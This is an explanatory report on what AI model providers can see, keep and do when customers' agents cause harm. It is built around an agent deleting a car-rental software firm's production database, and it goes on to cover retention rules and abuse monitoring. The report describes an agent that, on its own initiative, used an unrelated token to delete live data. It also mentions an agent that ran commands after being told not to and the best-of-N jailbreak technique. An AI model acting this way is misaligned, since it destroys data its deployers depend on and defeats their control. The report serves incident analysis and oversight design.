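# The model provider's role in incidents caused by customers' AI agents

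## Who is involved when a customer's agent causes harm

Many companies build AI agents on models they do not own. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, editing files or sending messages. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which trains it and sells access through an API (application programming interface), a way for one program to send requests to another. So when an agent deletes data or breaks into a system, the provider whose model produced the command often did not set the task, and may never have heard of the people harmed. What the provider can and should do about the harm depends a good deal on who else is involved between it and those people. A case from April 2026 involved nearly all of these parties.

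### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its clients depended on. The cloud company Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

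According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before clients see them. When it found that a login credential did not match, it set out "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a block of cloud storage. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves the caller has permission to act, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent used the token in a one-line command that called Railway's `volumeDelete` operation, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, which was stored on the volume, along with the backups.

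On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could access was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. Crane gave the same figure for how long he had waited without learning from Railway whether it could recover the data. By then his clients were working again, with large gaps in their data.

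Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). A copy of the announcement in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is dated Monday, perhaps because of time zones. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. The three months of bookings first reported lost were therefore recoverable, and most of the damage was a weekend of disruption.

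Crane and Railway disagree about the causes, though less than it first appears. Crane quoted Railway's documentation and complained that the company kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps "disaster backups" offsite, and that the deletion had made the user's backups look unavailable in the interface. Both accounts can be true, since the copies existed but nobody at Railway could tell the customer so for more than a day. Crane also wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered narrower tokens, but conceded that the choice was not obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required.

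Railway's dashboard had always let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used deleted immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

Cursor and Anthropic appear to have made no public response. ABC asked both for comment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* noted that Anthropic had yet to reply, and after the recovery Tom's Hardware had still seen no response from either company. Crane did not press Anthropic for an answer. He called the incident a failure by Cursor, by Railway and of backup design, and left "model-level responsibility" for a later article. His post ends with five demands: confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to a purpose, backups stored elsewhere, published recovery times, and safeguards that do not rely on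 written instructions to the model. Railway or Cursor could meet all of them without any action by Anthropic.

### How text becomes a deletion

A language model cannot delete anything. It produces text, and other software acts on the text. The steps go like this:

1. **Prompt.** A developer types a task. The agent software adds standing instructions, relevant code and a description of the tools available, and sends the bundle to the model. Cursor's users send it by way of Cursor's own servers. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does its "final prompt building" there, even for users who bring their own API key.
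2. **Model output.** The provider's servers run the model on the prompt and return its output.
3. **Tool call.** Part of that output may be a structured request that the software do something, such as run a particular command. At this point it is still only text, and nobody's data has changed.
4. **Execution.** The agent software runs the command on whatever machine it has access to. At PocketOS the command sent a request to Railway, and Railway's servers carried out the deletion.
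5. **Result.** The software adds whatever came back, whether an error or a success message, to the conversation and sends it to the model, which produces its next output.

The loop repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call or something interrupts it. A session is all the requests and tool calls in one such run. In the PocketOS session, the model would have received the credential mismatch as a tool result in step 5. The search for a token would have taken at least one more turn of the loop, and the deletion another.

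Software at three companies might have blocked the command. Anthropic could have withheld the output, Cursor could have declined to run it, and Railway could have rejected it. Cursor advertised such a safeguard. Crane quotes its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would damage a production environment. It is not known why they did not stop this one. Crane also describes a case from December 2025 in which a user told the agent to run nothing, and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves. The cause of a harmful command may therefore lie in the model that produced it, the agent software that failed to check it, or both.

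Abdelwahab explained that Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from a developer's terminal or an automated deployment script. The token was valid, so the API carried out the deletion.

Some agents involve fewer companies. For its own coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic supplies both the model and the software that executes the tool calls. That software still runs on the user's computer and sends prompts and model outputs over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page. Accidents have been reported with this arrangement too. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an alleged case involving Claude Code, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described a Claude agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes.

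### The parties and their records

No company in the PocketOS case has published its logs. The last column below is therefore an inference from how the loop works.

| Party | In the PocketOS case | Records it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic | Prompts received and outputs returned, including tool calls and their reported results, if its terms let it keep them |
| Customer (holds the account with the provider) | Cursor | Which user sent what, the assembled prompts, the outputs it passed on |
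| Deployer (puts the agent to work and gives it access) | PocketOS | The agent's visible conversation, project rules, local files, the token |
| Infrastructure host | Railway | The deletion request, the token behind it, the time, the backups |
| Deployer's clients | Car rental firms | Their own emails, calendars and payment records |
| Affected third parties | People collecting cars | Perhaps a booking confirmation |

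These roles can shift. If PocketOS had used its own Anthropic key in Cursor, it would have been both the customer and the deployer. Ownership can change too. Hof (2026), in *Trump kneecaps Anthropic, SpaceX bags Cursor and Databricks debuts AI agent coworker*, reported SpaceX's purchase of Cursor two months after the deletion.

Anthropic's row is the least certain. Cursor names Anthropic among the outside companies that see its users' code, but it offers a Privacy Mode, on by default for teams, that bars model providers from storing what they receive. It is not public whether PocketOS had this mode on, so Anthropic may have had no data left to examine by the time Crane posted.

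Even complete logs from one company would cover only part of the incident. Railway could see that a valid token had deleted a volume, but not what task had led to the deletion. Anthropic's servers processed the text leading up to the command, but that text may not have shown that the volume held a live business's data.

Crane did publish two pieces of the session, the deletion command and the agent's answer when he asked it to explain itself. He and most of the press called that answer a confession. In it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. The answer is weak evidence of what went wrong. As Live Science pointed out, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them, and they have a known tendency to tell users what will please them. An angry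 question after a disaster can therefore prompt an apology. The rule quoted most fully in the answer also doesn't match what happened, since it forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume without using git. The guess about staging may well be the true explanation, but to check it, an investigator would want the model's output from before the deletion, from the session record at Cursor or Anthropic.

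The people harmed were also in different positions. PocketOS is a harmed deployer. It chose the agent, wrote rules for it, left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and could complain to Cursor and Railway through its existing dealings with them. The rental firms chose none of this, but they had a contract with PocketOS. A traveller at the rental counter had no contract with PocketOS or Anthropic, and is an affected third party in the strict sense. *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses as harmed, but not the travellers.

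A deployer knows it was running an agent, and it can read the conversation, hand it over, and ask for help. The traveller probably doesn't know an agent was involved, and would not think to ask Anthropic.

### Misuse and malfunction

The PocketOS incident was a malfunction, meaning that the agent caused harm against its deployer's wishes. Misuse is harm that a person directs, such as using an agent to break into a company's network. The AI Incident Database makes a similar distinction. It lists the PocketOS deletion under system failures, marks the intent as "unintentional", and has a separate category for malicious actors and misuse. Software assigned those labels, but they fit Crane's account.

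Misuse and malfunction call for nearly opposite behaviour from a model provider. In a case of misuse, the person behind the account is usually the adversary, who will disguise the request and would be tipped off by a warning. In a malfunction, the deployer is a victim and the best available witness, and would welcome being contacted. Misuse may also be visible in the request itself, such as a request to break into a network. When an agent malfunctions, the request looks routine, such as a request to fix a problem in a staging environment, and the trouble appears only in what the model does next.

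Misuse can be hard to tell from an accident from the outside. A thief with a stolen token could have sent Railway the same command that the agent sent. An outsider can also hide instructions in a web page, which an agent then carries out while working for somebody else. That counts as misuse because a person directed the harm, even though the deployer is as innocent as Crane was.

### What a provider might do

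When a customer's agent goes wrong, the model provider can potentially detect the harm, investigate how it happened, stop the agent, or warn the people in danger. For each task, it helps to ask three separate questions: whether the provider can do it, given what reaches its servers and what it keeps; whether it is allowed to, given its contracts and the law; and whether it should, given the false alarms, the loss of privacy and the chance that somebody else is better placed. People discussing incidents often skip from the first question to the last, but the fact that Anthropic's servers produced the command shows only that Anthropic had a chance to notice it.

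Anthropic could in principle have detected the deletion call at PocketOS, because the call left its servers as text that a program could have checked. It is harder to say whether such a check would be worth having, since developers routinely delete volumes on purpose and a filter that blocked every deletion would make the agent useless for ordinary work. An alert to a human reviewer would have arrived long after the nine seconds had passed.

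Even if the record survives, a lack of permission may block an investigation. Crane had the strongest interest in an answer, but the account with Anthropic presumably belonged to Cursor, and it is not clear whose consent Anthropic would have needed to open the session and tell Crane what was in it.

Refusing the agent's further requests would have achieved little here, because a single request did all the damage. If the provider could not tell one Cursor user from another, a refusal would also have cut off many developers who had done nothing wrong. A warning to Crane would have been redundant, since he had contacted Railway within ten minutes. A warning would be far more useful to someone who does not yet know that anything has happened, such as the owner of a system that an agent has broken into.

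Railway's 48-hour delay protects its users whichever model sends the command, and it has little downside. Together with Crane's own list of demands, this supports a fair case that nobody should have asked anything of Anthropic. But the delay protects only data on Railway. The 48,000 files in TechRadar's story had no cloud host to protect them, and the next agent with a stray token may find a different company's old endpoint. The provider's model is involved every time, so the provider is better placed than any single host to notice recurring mistakes. That is a good reason for it to study these incidents afterwards, but a much weaker reason for it to intervene while an agent is working.

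## What the provider can and cannot see of an agent

To learn from its customers' incidents, a provider has to start with the requests that reach its servers. These can include source code, business records and sometimes passwords. But they only describe the agent's work, most of which happens on other people's computers.

### The parts of a request

Take the request that produced the PocketOS deletion. Nobody has published it, but the format of Anthropic's API is public, so it would have had roughly these parts:

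- a system prompt, meaning the standing instructions from Cursor, probably with PocketOS's own rules added
- tool definitions, which describe what the agent can do, such as run a command or edit a file
- the history, which is the developer's task and the model's output so far
- tool results, which by then would have included the credential mismatch and the Railway token
- account and network details, such as the API key, the time and the internet address of the calling machine. Since Cursor's servers made the call, these would normally point to Cursor and not to PocketOS.

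Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the agent software resends the system prompt, tools and earlier messages on every turn. A request from late in a run can therefore contain most of that run, and an investigator who finds one may not need the others.

The provider also records the model's output, including tool calls, and the results of any automated checks. OpenAI says its abuse monitoring logs may contain "classifier outputs", which are the results of programs that sort content into categories such as likely rule violations.

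The provider also has the model's hidden reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives customers the full text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API returns at most a summary written by a different model, and many newer models return an empty field by default. The API also returns a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software keeps and sends back on the next turn for Anthropic's servers to decrypt. OpenAI does much the same for customers who don't store their conversations with it. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, looked for the reasoning in Claude Code's session logs and found a 600-character signature with no text.

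Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, reasons this way only if the customer's software turns the feature on, and it then returns a summary by default. Cursor may therefore have a summary of the reasoning before the deletion, or the feature may have been off and produced no reasoning to record. If the provider has kept nothing, the only copy of the full reasoning may be an encrypted one held by the customer. Anthropic could presumably decrypt it for an investigation, but no setting lets the customer decrypt it.

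The provider usually doesn't see the action itself. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the standard tools for running commands and editing files work in the customer's environment. The customer's software controls how much of the outcome is sent back. It can shorten an error message, drop a warning, or stop before it sends anything. The provider doesn't learn what a token permits unless somebody has written that into the conversation, and it doesn't see a manager click "approve" in the customer's own interface. Crane did not know that his token could delete storage, so the request to Anthropic probably contained no sign of it.

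Some tools are exceptions. Anthropic runs web searches and a code execution service on its own servers, so it can observe those actions directly. An agent can also use outside companies' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. The provider may relay the call, but the outside company carries it out and keeps its own records.

### What Anthropic learned from a million tool calls

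Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates what a provider can learn from API traffic. For the study, which covered late 2025 and early 2026, the researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API. Claude read each call with its system prompt and conversation history, and estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working and whether a human was involved. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading customers' data themselves, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. They also studied Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions.

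In the API results, about 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a human must approve an action. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

All three figures depend on what Claude could infer from the text. When the researchers checked its work by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript can contain a person's message because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. That is reasonable for the error it measured, but the estimates could also be too low, because a person may review an agent's work later without leaving any trace in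 the API. The true share could be above or below 73%, though the available evidence suggests it is somewhat lower.

The 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls in this sample. Whether an action is irreversible can also depend on facts that are not in the conversation. For instance, the PocketOS deletion could be reversed only because Railway had backups that probably never appeared in the agent's session.

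The sample also consists of calls, not agents, so an agent that edits files two hundred times in a run has two hundred times the weight of one that makes a single payment. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the averages mostly describe coding agents. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the hardest tasks and 87% on the simplest.

Some of the riskiest groups of calls looked alarming, including one that consisted of building backdoors to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features. Anthropic believes that many of these were security tests, but it could not separate tests from real attacks. To protect privacy, its method also leaves out any group of actions that comes from too few customers, so one company's malfunctioning agent might never appear in the results. The study is useful as a survey of agent use, but it should not be relied on to detect incidents.

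Another group of calls involved automatic cryptocurrency trades, and Anthropic could not tell whether anyone had executed them. When a model produces an order to buy, the customer's software might send it to an exchange, to a simulator that uses play money, or nowhere. The next request may contain the message "order filled", but a good simulator returns the same message, so somebody would have to ask the exchange to find out whether the trade took place.

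The researchers could see much more in Claude Code, where they had a view of whole sessions. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile), measured by how long the agent worked before it stopped, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Newer users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many were still watching. The researchers could not have gotten any of these numbers from the API sample, because it doesn't record where a run begins or when a user steps in. A later Anthropic study used the same whole-session view for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

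### Why requests are hard to join into sessions

Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions. For a simple agent, though, a program should often be able to link them by matching their opening text. If every request repeats the history, the second request begins with the text of the first.

The provider can't always link an agent's requests by matching how they begin. A long run can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in, so the agent software replaces the older turns with a summary, a step known as compaction. The software may also insert reminders or change the list of tools. After any of these edits, the new request no longer begins like the old one. An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, which starts with a fresh prompt, and some turns may go to a different company's model. Matching can also connect requests that don't belong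 together, for instance when a developer starts the same task three times. If the provider has not stored the earlier requests, it can't match new ones to them.

Anthropic has since changed its API in a way that probably helps with tracing incidents, because a conversation history that stays the same is easier to match. On several recent models, accounts created since 31 August 2026 can no longer freely edit the conversation that comes before a block of hidden reasoning. The API checks that the system prompt, tools and messages are the ones that produced the reasoning, and returns an error if they differ. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. Anthropic introduced it to prevent distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), which it prohibits without authorisation. Tracing incidents was not a stated aim.

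But the change doesn't link a second agent to the one that started it. Developers can also choose to have the API drop the affected reasoning, and can then edit the history as before. Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, tells customers who remove secrets or personal data from a conversation to also remove all the reasoning that follows. Customers who are careful about privacy may therefore break the chain more often than others.

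A customer can also link its requests for the provider. OpenAI lets customers identify the earlier response that a request continues, or attach the request to a stored conversation. When a customer turns storage off, its software resends the history instead of identifying an earlier response. Storage is always off under zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement in which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after answering. The customers with the most sensitive data are therefore likely to be the hardest to follow. A safety identifier, a pseudonymous label for each of a customer's end users, narrows the search to one user but does not identify the run.

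Agent software could easily send a run number with each request to show which requests belong to the same run. This would do little against misuse, because an attacker could fake the number or leave it out. But when an agent malfunctions, the deployer has no such reason to hide the link between requests, and a run number would save an investigator much of the guesswork.

### How the view depends on the route

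How much the provider can see depends heavily on how the customer accesses the model. The first six routes in the table are based on Anthropic's arrangements, and other providers' terms may differ.

| Route | What the model provider can see | Can it follow a whole session? | Who holds the content logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Requests and outputs, plus the actions of tools it runs itself | Only where it can link the requests | Provider |
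| Provider's own agent product, such as Claude Code, on the provider's servers | The same, plus product data such as approvals and interruptions | Yes | Provider, with a copy on the user's computer |
| Agent that the provider hosts, such as Claude Managed Agents | The full transcript and the actions of hosted tools | Yes | Provider, or the customer if it hosts the agent itself |
| Amazon Bedrock, or Google Cloud (Google managed) | No prompts or outputs | No | Amazon or Google |
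| Claude Platform on AWS, or Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Much the same as the direct API | Only where it can link the requests | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Much the same as the direct API | Only where it can link the requests | Anthropic, as data processor |
| Reseller | What the reseller forwards, usually under the reseller's account | Depends on the reseller and the route behind it | Reseller, and possibly whoever runs the model |
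| Downloaded open weights | Nothing | No | Deployer, or its hosting company |

Which company handles a customer's data depends on how the customer buys Claude. Amazon sells it through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf), and through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon is the processor. Google Cloud offers the same choice, labeled "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed". In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic lists itself as the data processor. For some of Anthropic's newest models, the company holding the data must keep it for a period, but data from Bedrock and the Google-managed service still stays with the cloud company.

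AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon stores and processes any retained inputs and outputs and does not share them with model providers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each provider's models run in dedicated Amazon accounts that the provider cannot enter. The security research firm Securosis has argued that a launch on Bedrock broke this promise. The terms may have changed since, or Securosis may have read them differently, but Amazon's and Anthropic's documentation now agree that Amazon holds any retained content.

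If the PocketOS agent had called Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic could not have looked up the session, and an investigator would have had to ask Amazon. The name of the agent product isn't enough to determine which company to ask. Claude Code, for example, can also run on models from Bedrock, and Anthropic then refers users to the cloud company's retention policies.

When a deployer buys access to a model through a reseller, even the deployer may have trouble working out who has the records. OpenRouter sells many companies' models through a single API. On its page for Claude Fable 5.1, it tells customers that enforcement of the rule against editing earlier turns depends on which company serves the model. Cursor is in a similar position when it uses its own account with Anthropic.

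Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without contacting the developer. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user notes that OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to its reasoning text. The deployer can therefore read reasoning that customers of the hosted models cannot, while OpenAI receives no record of the run.

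### Records that customers can export

After an incident, a customer might want to download the provider's record of what its agent did. Anthropic offers a Compliance API, but what it returns depends on which product the customer bought.

For companies on Claude Enterprise, the plan for staff who use Claude's own apps, Anthropic's *Compliance API* offers chats, files and session transcripts, including sessions in Claude Code. A company that builds its own agents on the API gets only the Activity Feed, a list of events such as new API keys and changed settings. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* confirms that API customers cannot get prompts and responses this way, so they can use the feed to find out who created an API key but not what an agent did with it. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, the feed keeps events for six years but starts recording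 only when the customer first enables the service.

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a separate service that records when Anthropic's staff look at a customer's content. Each entry gives the time, the team and a reason, and one permitted reason is investigating an incident that affects the customer. Entries arrive within two business days. Automated checks leave no entry, so they may have examined the content even if the list is empty. The service requires Anthropic's approval and doesn't cover Bedrock, Google-managed models or Microsoft Foundry. If Cursor had been enrolled in a service like this in April, it might have learned whether anyone at Anthropic had opened the PocketOS session, but PocketOS would have had to ask Cursor for that information.

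The fullest record of an agent's activity is usually the one the deployer makes. Anthropic's tools can export data through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs to a monitoring system of the customer's choice. Anthropic's kit for building agents can report which tools an agent called, how long each model request took and where failures occurred. Claude Code offers traces that connect each prompt to the requests and tool executions it set off, a connection that ordinary API traffic doesn't show. But tracing is off by default, so it captures an incident only if the deployer has already turned it on.

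### Reconstructing a ten-step run

Suppose an online shop has built an agent on the direct API to reorder stock overnight, and one morning the owner finds that it has bought 8,000 phone cases. Assume the provider has kept everything it received and produced, including the model's hidden reasoning. The table compares those records with what happened.

| Step | What happened | What the API records contain | What is missing, and who may have it |
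|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A timer started the agent with the task of reordering anything that was running low | The system prompt, tools and task | The fact that a timer started it (shop) |
| 2 | The agent looked up stock levels | The call and its result | Whether the figures were current (shop) |
| 3 | It looked up past sales, and the software sent back only the first 200 rows | The call and 200 rows | The remaining rows (shop) |
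| 4 | It gave the price comparison to a second agent | The handover, and separate requests from the second agent | A reliable link between the two (shop) |
| 5 | The second agent consulted another company's model | The answer, if the software passed it on | The full exchange (shop, other provider) |
| 6 | The first agent called for an order of 4,000 cases | The call and the hidden reasoning | Nothing about the model's decision |
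| 7 | A manager approved the order on a phone | Nothing | The approval, and what the manager saw (shop) |
| 8 | The order timed out, the software sent it again, and the supplier accepted both | One result, "order accepted" | The duplicate order (shop, supplier) |
| 9 | The software replaced the history with a summary | A new request with a shorter history | A reliable link to the earlier steps (shop) |
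| 10 | The agent called for a confirmation email, and the software shut down | The call | Whether the email went out (shop's mail service) |

An investigator with only the API records would find one order for 4,000 cases, which shows that the model did not order 8,000. But the records contain no trace of the manager's approval, so the investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent had spent the money without any human check. The duplicate order, which doubled the bill, appears only in the shop's logs and the supplier's.

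The shop can find the duplicate, but it can't read the reasoning behind the figure of 4,000, which might show whether the shortened sales data misled the model. Every response from Anthropic's API carries a message ID, and Anthropic advises customers to log it with their own records of the request. If the shop gives the provider the ID from step 6, the provider should be able to find that exchange. The history inside it still covers the first agent's earlier steps, so nobody would need to link the session to answer this question.

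## How long the records last and who controls them

A message ID is useful only while the provider still has the exchange it identifies. The provider keeps most API customers' exchanges for about 30 days, but discards the prompts of some of the most cautious customers as soon as it has answered. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules in 2026, after a dispute over whether safety monitoring justifies keeping the data of banks, hospitals and law firms. As a result, some customers now store the records themselves while the provider's software checks them.

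### The default rules

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if that is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". This wording would let OpenAI keep a record to help a third party harmed by an agent, but someone would have to alert OpenAI before the record expired.

Some features also store content, which OpenAI calls application state, so that the customer can pick up where it left off. OpenAI's Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and a stored conversation stays until the customer deletes it. An agent built on stored conversations can therefore leave a transcript on OpenAI's servers long after the abuse monitoring logs have been deleted. When a customer buys models through Azure, Microsoft keeps this kind of data in the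 customer's own Azure account, and the customer can delete it at any time.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. If its automated checks flag a conversation as breaking its usage policy, it can keep the content for up to two years and the checks' scores for up to seven. It keeps data attached to feedback, such as a bug report, for five years, so a deployer who promptly reports a bad run may get at least part of the record kept longer.

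The longer retention periods mostly help in cases of misuse, because checks are less likely to flag a malfunctioning agent's routine-looking requests. Under its standard terms, Anthropic would have deleted its records of the 24 April PocketOS session by about 24 May unless a check had flagged the session, even if Cursor's Privacy Mode was off.

Under Google's terms in 2025, its Gemini API for developers kept prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect abuse, while its enterprise cloud platform logged prompts when an automated check found something suspicious. Google may have changed these terms since.

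### What zero data retention leaves behind

OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep their content out of its abuse monitoring logs. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, the logs leave out prompts and responses, but the customer can still use features that store application state. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also turns off storage in the Responses API. Under both, the customer is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

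Some customers need these controls because of where they want to store their data. A customer that wants to store data in Japan, for example, must have Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, so OpenAI's abuse logs will not include the content of the work done by the customer's agents.

Anthropic makes an exception to ZDR where it needs the data to comply with the law or combat misuse. Quite a few other things can also survive ZDR at one company or the other:

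- **Files and stored conversations.** Some features can't work without storage. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, whatever its ZDR agreement provides, and OpenAI does not offer ZDR for stored conversations.
- **Short-lived caches.** OpenAI may hold an encrypted, partly processed form of a prompt for up to 24 hours, to save work when the same text comes back. Anthropic does something similar for structured outputs, which are responses that have to follow a fixed format.
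- **Images of suspected child abuse.** OpenAI keeps these for manual review because US law requires it to report them.
- **Account and usage data.** OpenAI does not count billing records and usage statistics as customer content.

A provider investigating an incident under zero data retention (ZDR) could probably confirm, for example, that an account sent 400 requests between 2 and 3 a.m., but not what the requests contained.

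### The dispute over 30-day retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew ZDR for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They were the first "Covered Models", Anthropic's term for models capable enough to need extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, anyone who uses such a model must let the company holding the data keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. The rule also applies on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Little changed for customers on standard terms, because Anthropic already kept their data for about that long.

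Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping records on the grounds that some attacks are hard to spot in any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Hundreds of near-copies are a clear sign of an attack, but a program can count them only if somebody has kept the earlier ones. Anthropic made the same argument about espionage and data extortion campaigns, which can spread over many sessions.

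Many regulated companies accepted this argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes two main obstacles. A bank that lets a new vendor store its data has to notify its customers and update contracts. Many companies must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic employee reviewing a flagged conversation might not qualify.

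Anthropic knew the policy would be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors didn't adopt the rule, and on 19 August, about a week after the report, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR).

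OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an honest security engineer, but together they look more like preparation for an attack. The companies disagreed about who should hold the text needed to compare the conversations.

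On 1 September Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), after consulting more than 100 customers, including members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Meanwhile, it could check these customers' requests as they arrived but could not compare stored ones, even though it had called retention essential a few weeks earlier. The customers' size and the limit to internal uses presumably made the risk acceptable, but the exception weakens the claim that the 30-day rule was indispensable.

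Anthropic kept 30-day retention as the default and applied it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its temporary offer of zero data retention (ZDR) is open only to qualifying customers and covers the Fable models but not Mythos. The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

### How Private Safety Processing works

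OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) outlines the system. The consultancy Convective adds details from OpenAI's implementation guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. For a ZDR customer, the steps are roughly these:

1. **Answer.** The customer's agent sends a request, and OpenAI's model answers it. OpenAI's existing checks examine this exchange by itself.
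2. **Selection.** If a classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule picks it, the system makes a record of it.
3. **Storage.** The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days away. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry with the record's location, but no copy.
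4. **Review.** Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.
5. **Alert.** The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, and can use these to decide whether to restrict the account.
6. **Follow-up.** The customer investigates in its own systems. It can choose to send content to OpenAI, for instance to appeal against a restriction.

Step 2 limits how useful the records are after an accident, because the system never writes a request to the customer's storage if no classifier flags it and the sampling rule skips it. The order for 4,000 phone cases would probably have left no record there.

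Customers can add their own encryption keys, and then OpenAI's key alone can't open a record. OpenAI already offers a key management feature for other stored data. It generates a key to encrypt the data, then has the customer's cloud account encrypt that key with a master key the customer manages. To read the data later, OpenAI needs the customer's cloud account to decrypt the first key, so the customer can cut off access.

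This protects the content from a curious employee or a thief at OpenAI, but not from the monitoring software, which has to read it. Customers must trust the software to pass on only the category and severity. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argued that such a system is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. He also pointed out that OpenAI has never presented the system as a forensic record.

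OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective. It has published a technical white paper, and its developer documentation refers customers to an appendix for the terms of one variant. Its API reference includes a command for retrieving a safety alert, so customers can feed alerts into their own software.

### When OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention

OpenAI's position was closer to Anthropic's than the August announcement suggested. Even for customers who have zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for those controls after notifying the affected customer in writing.

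Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Automated systems can examine the content, but OpenAI's staff can't unless the law requires it. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of the remaining requests.

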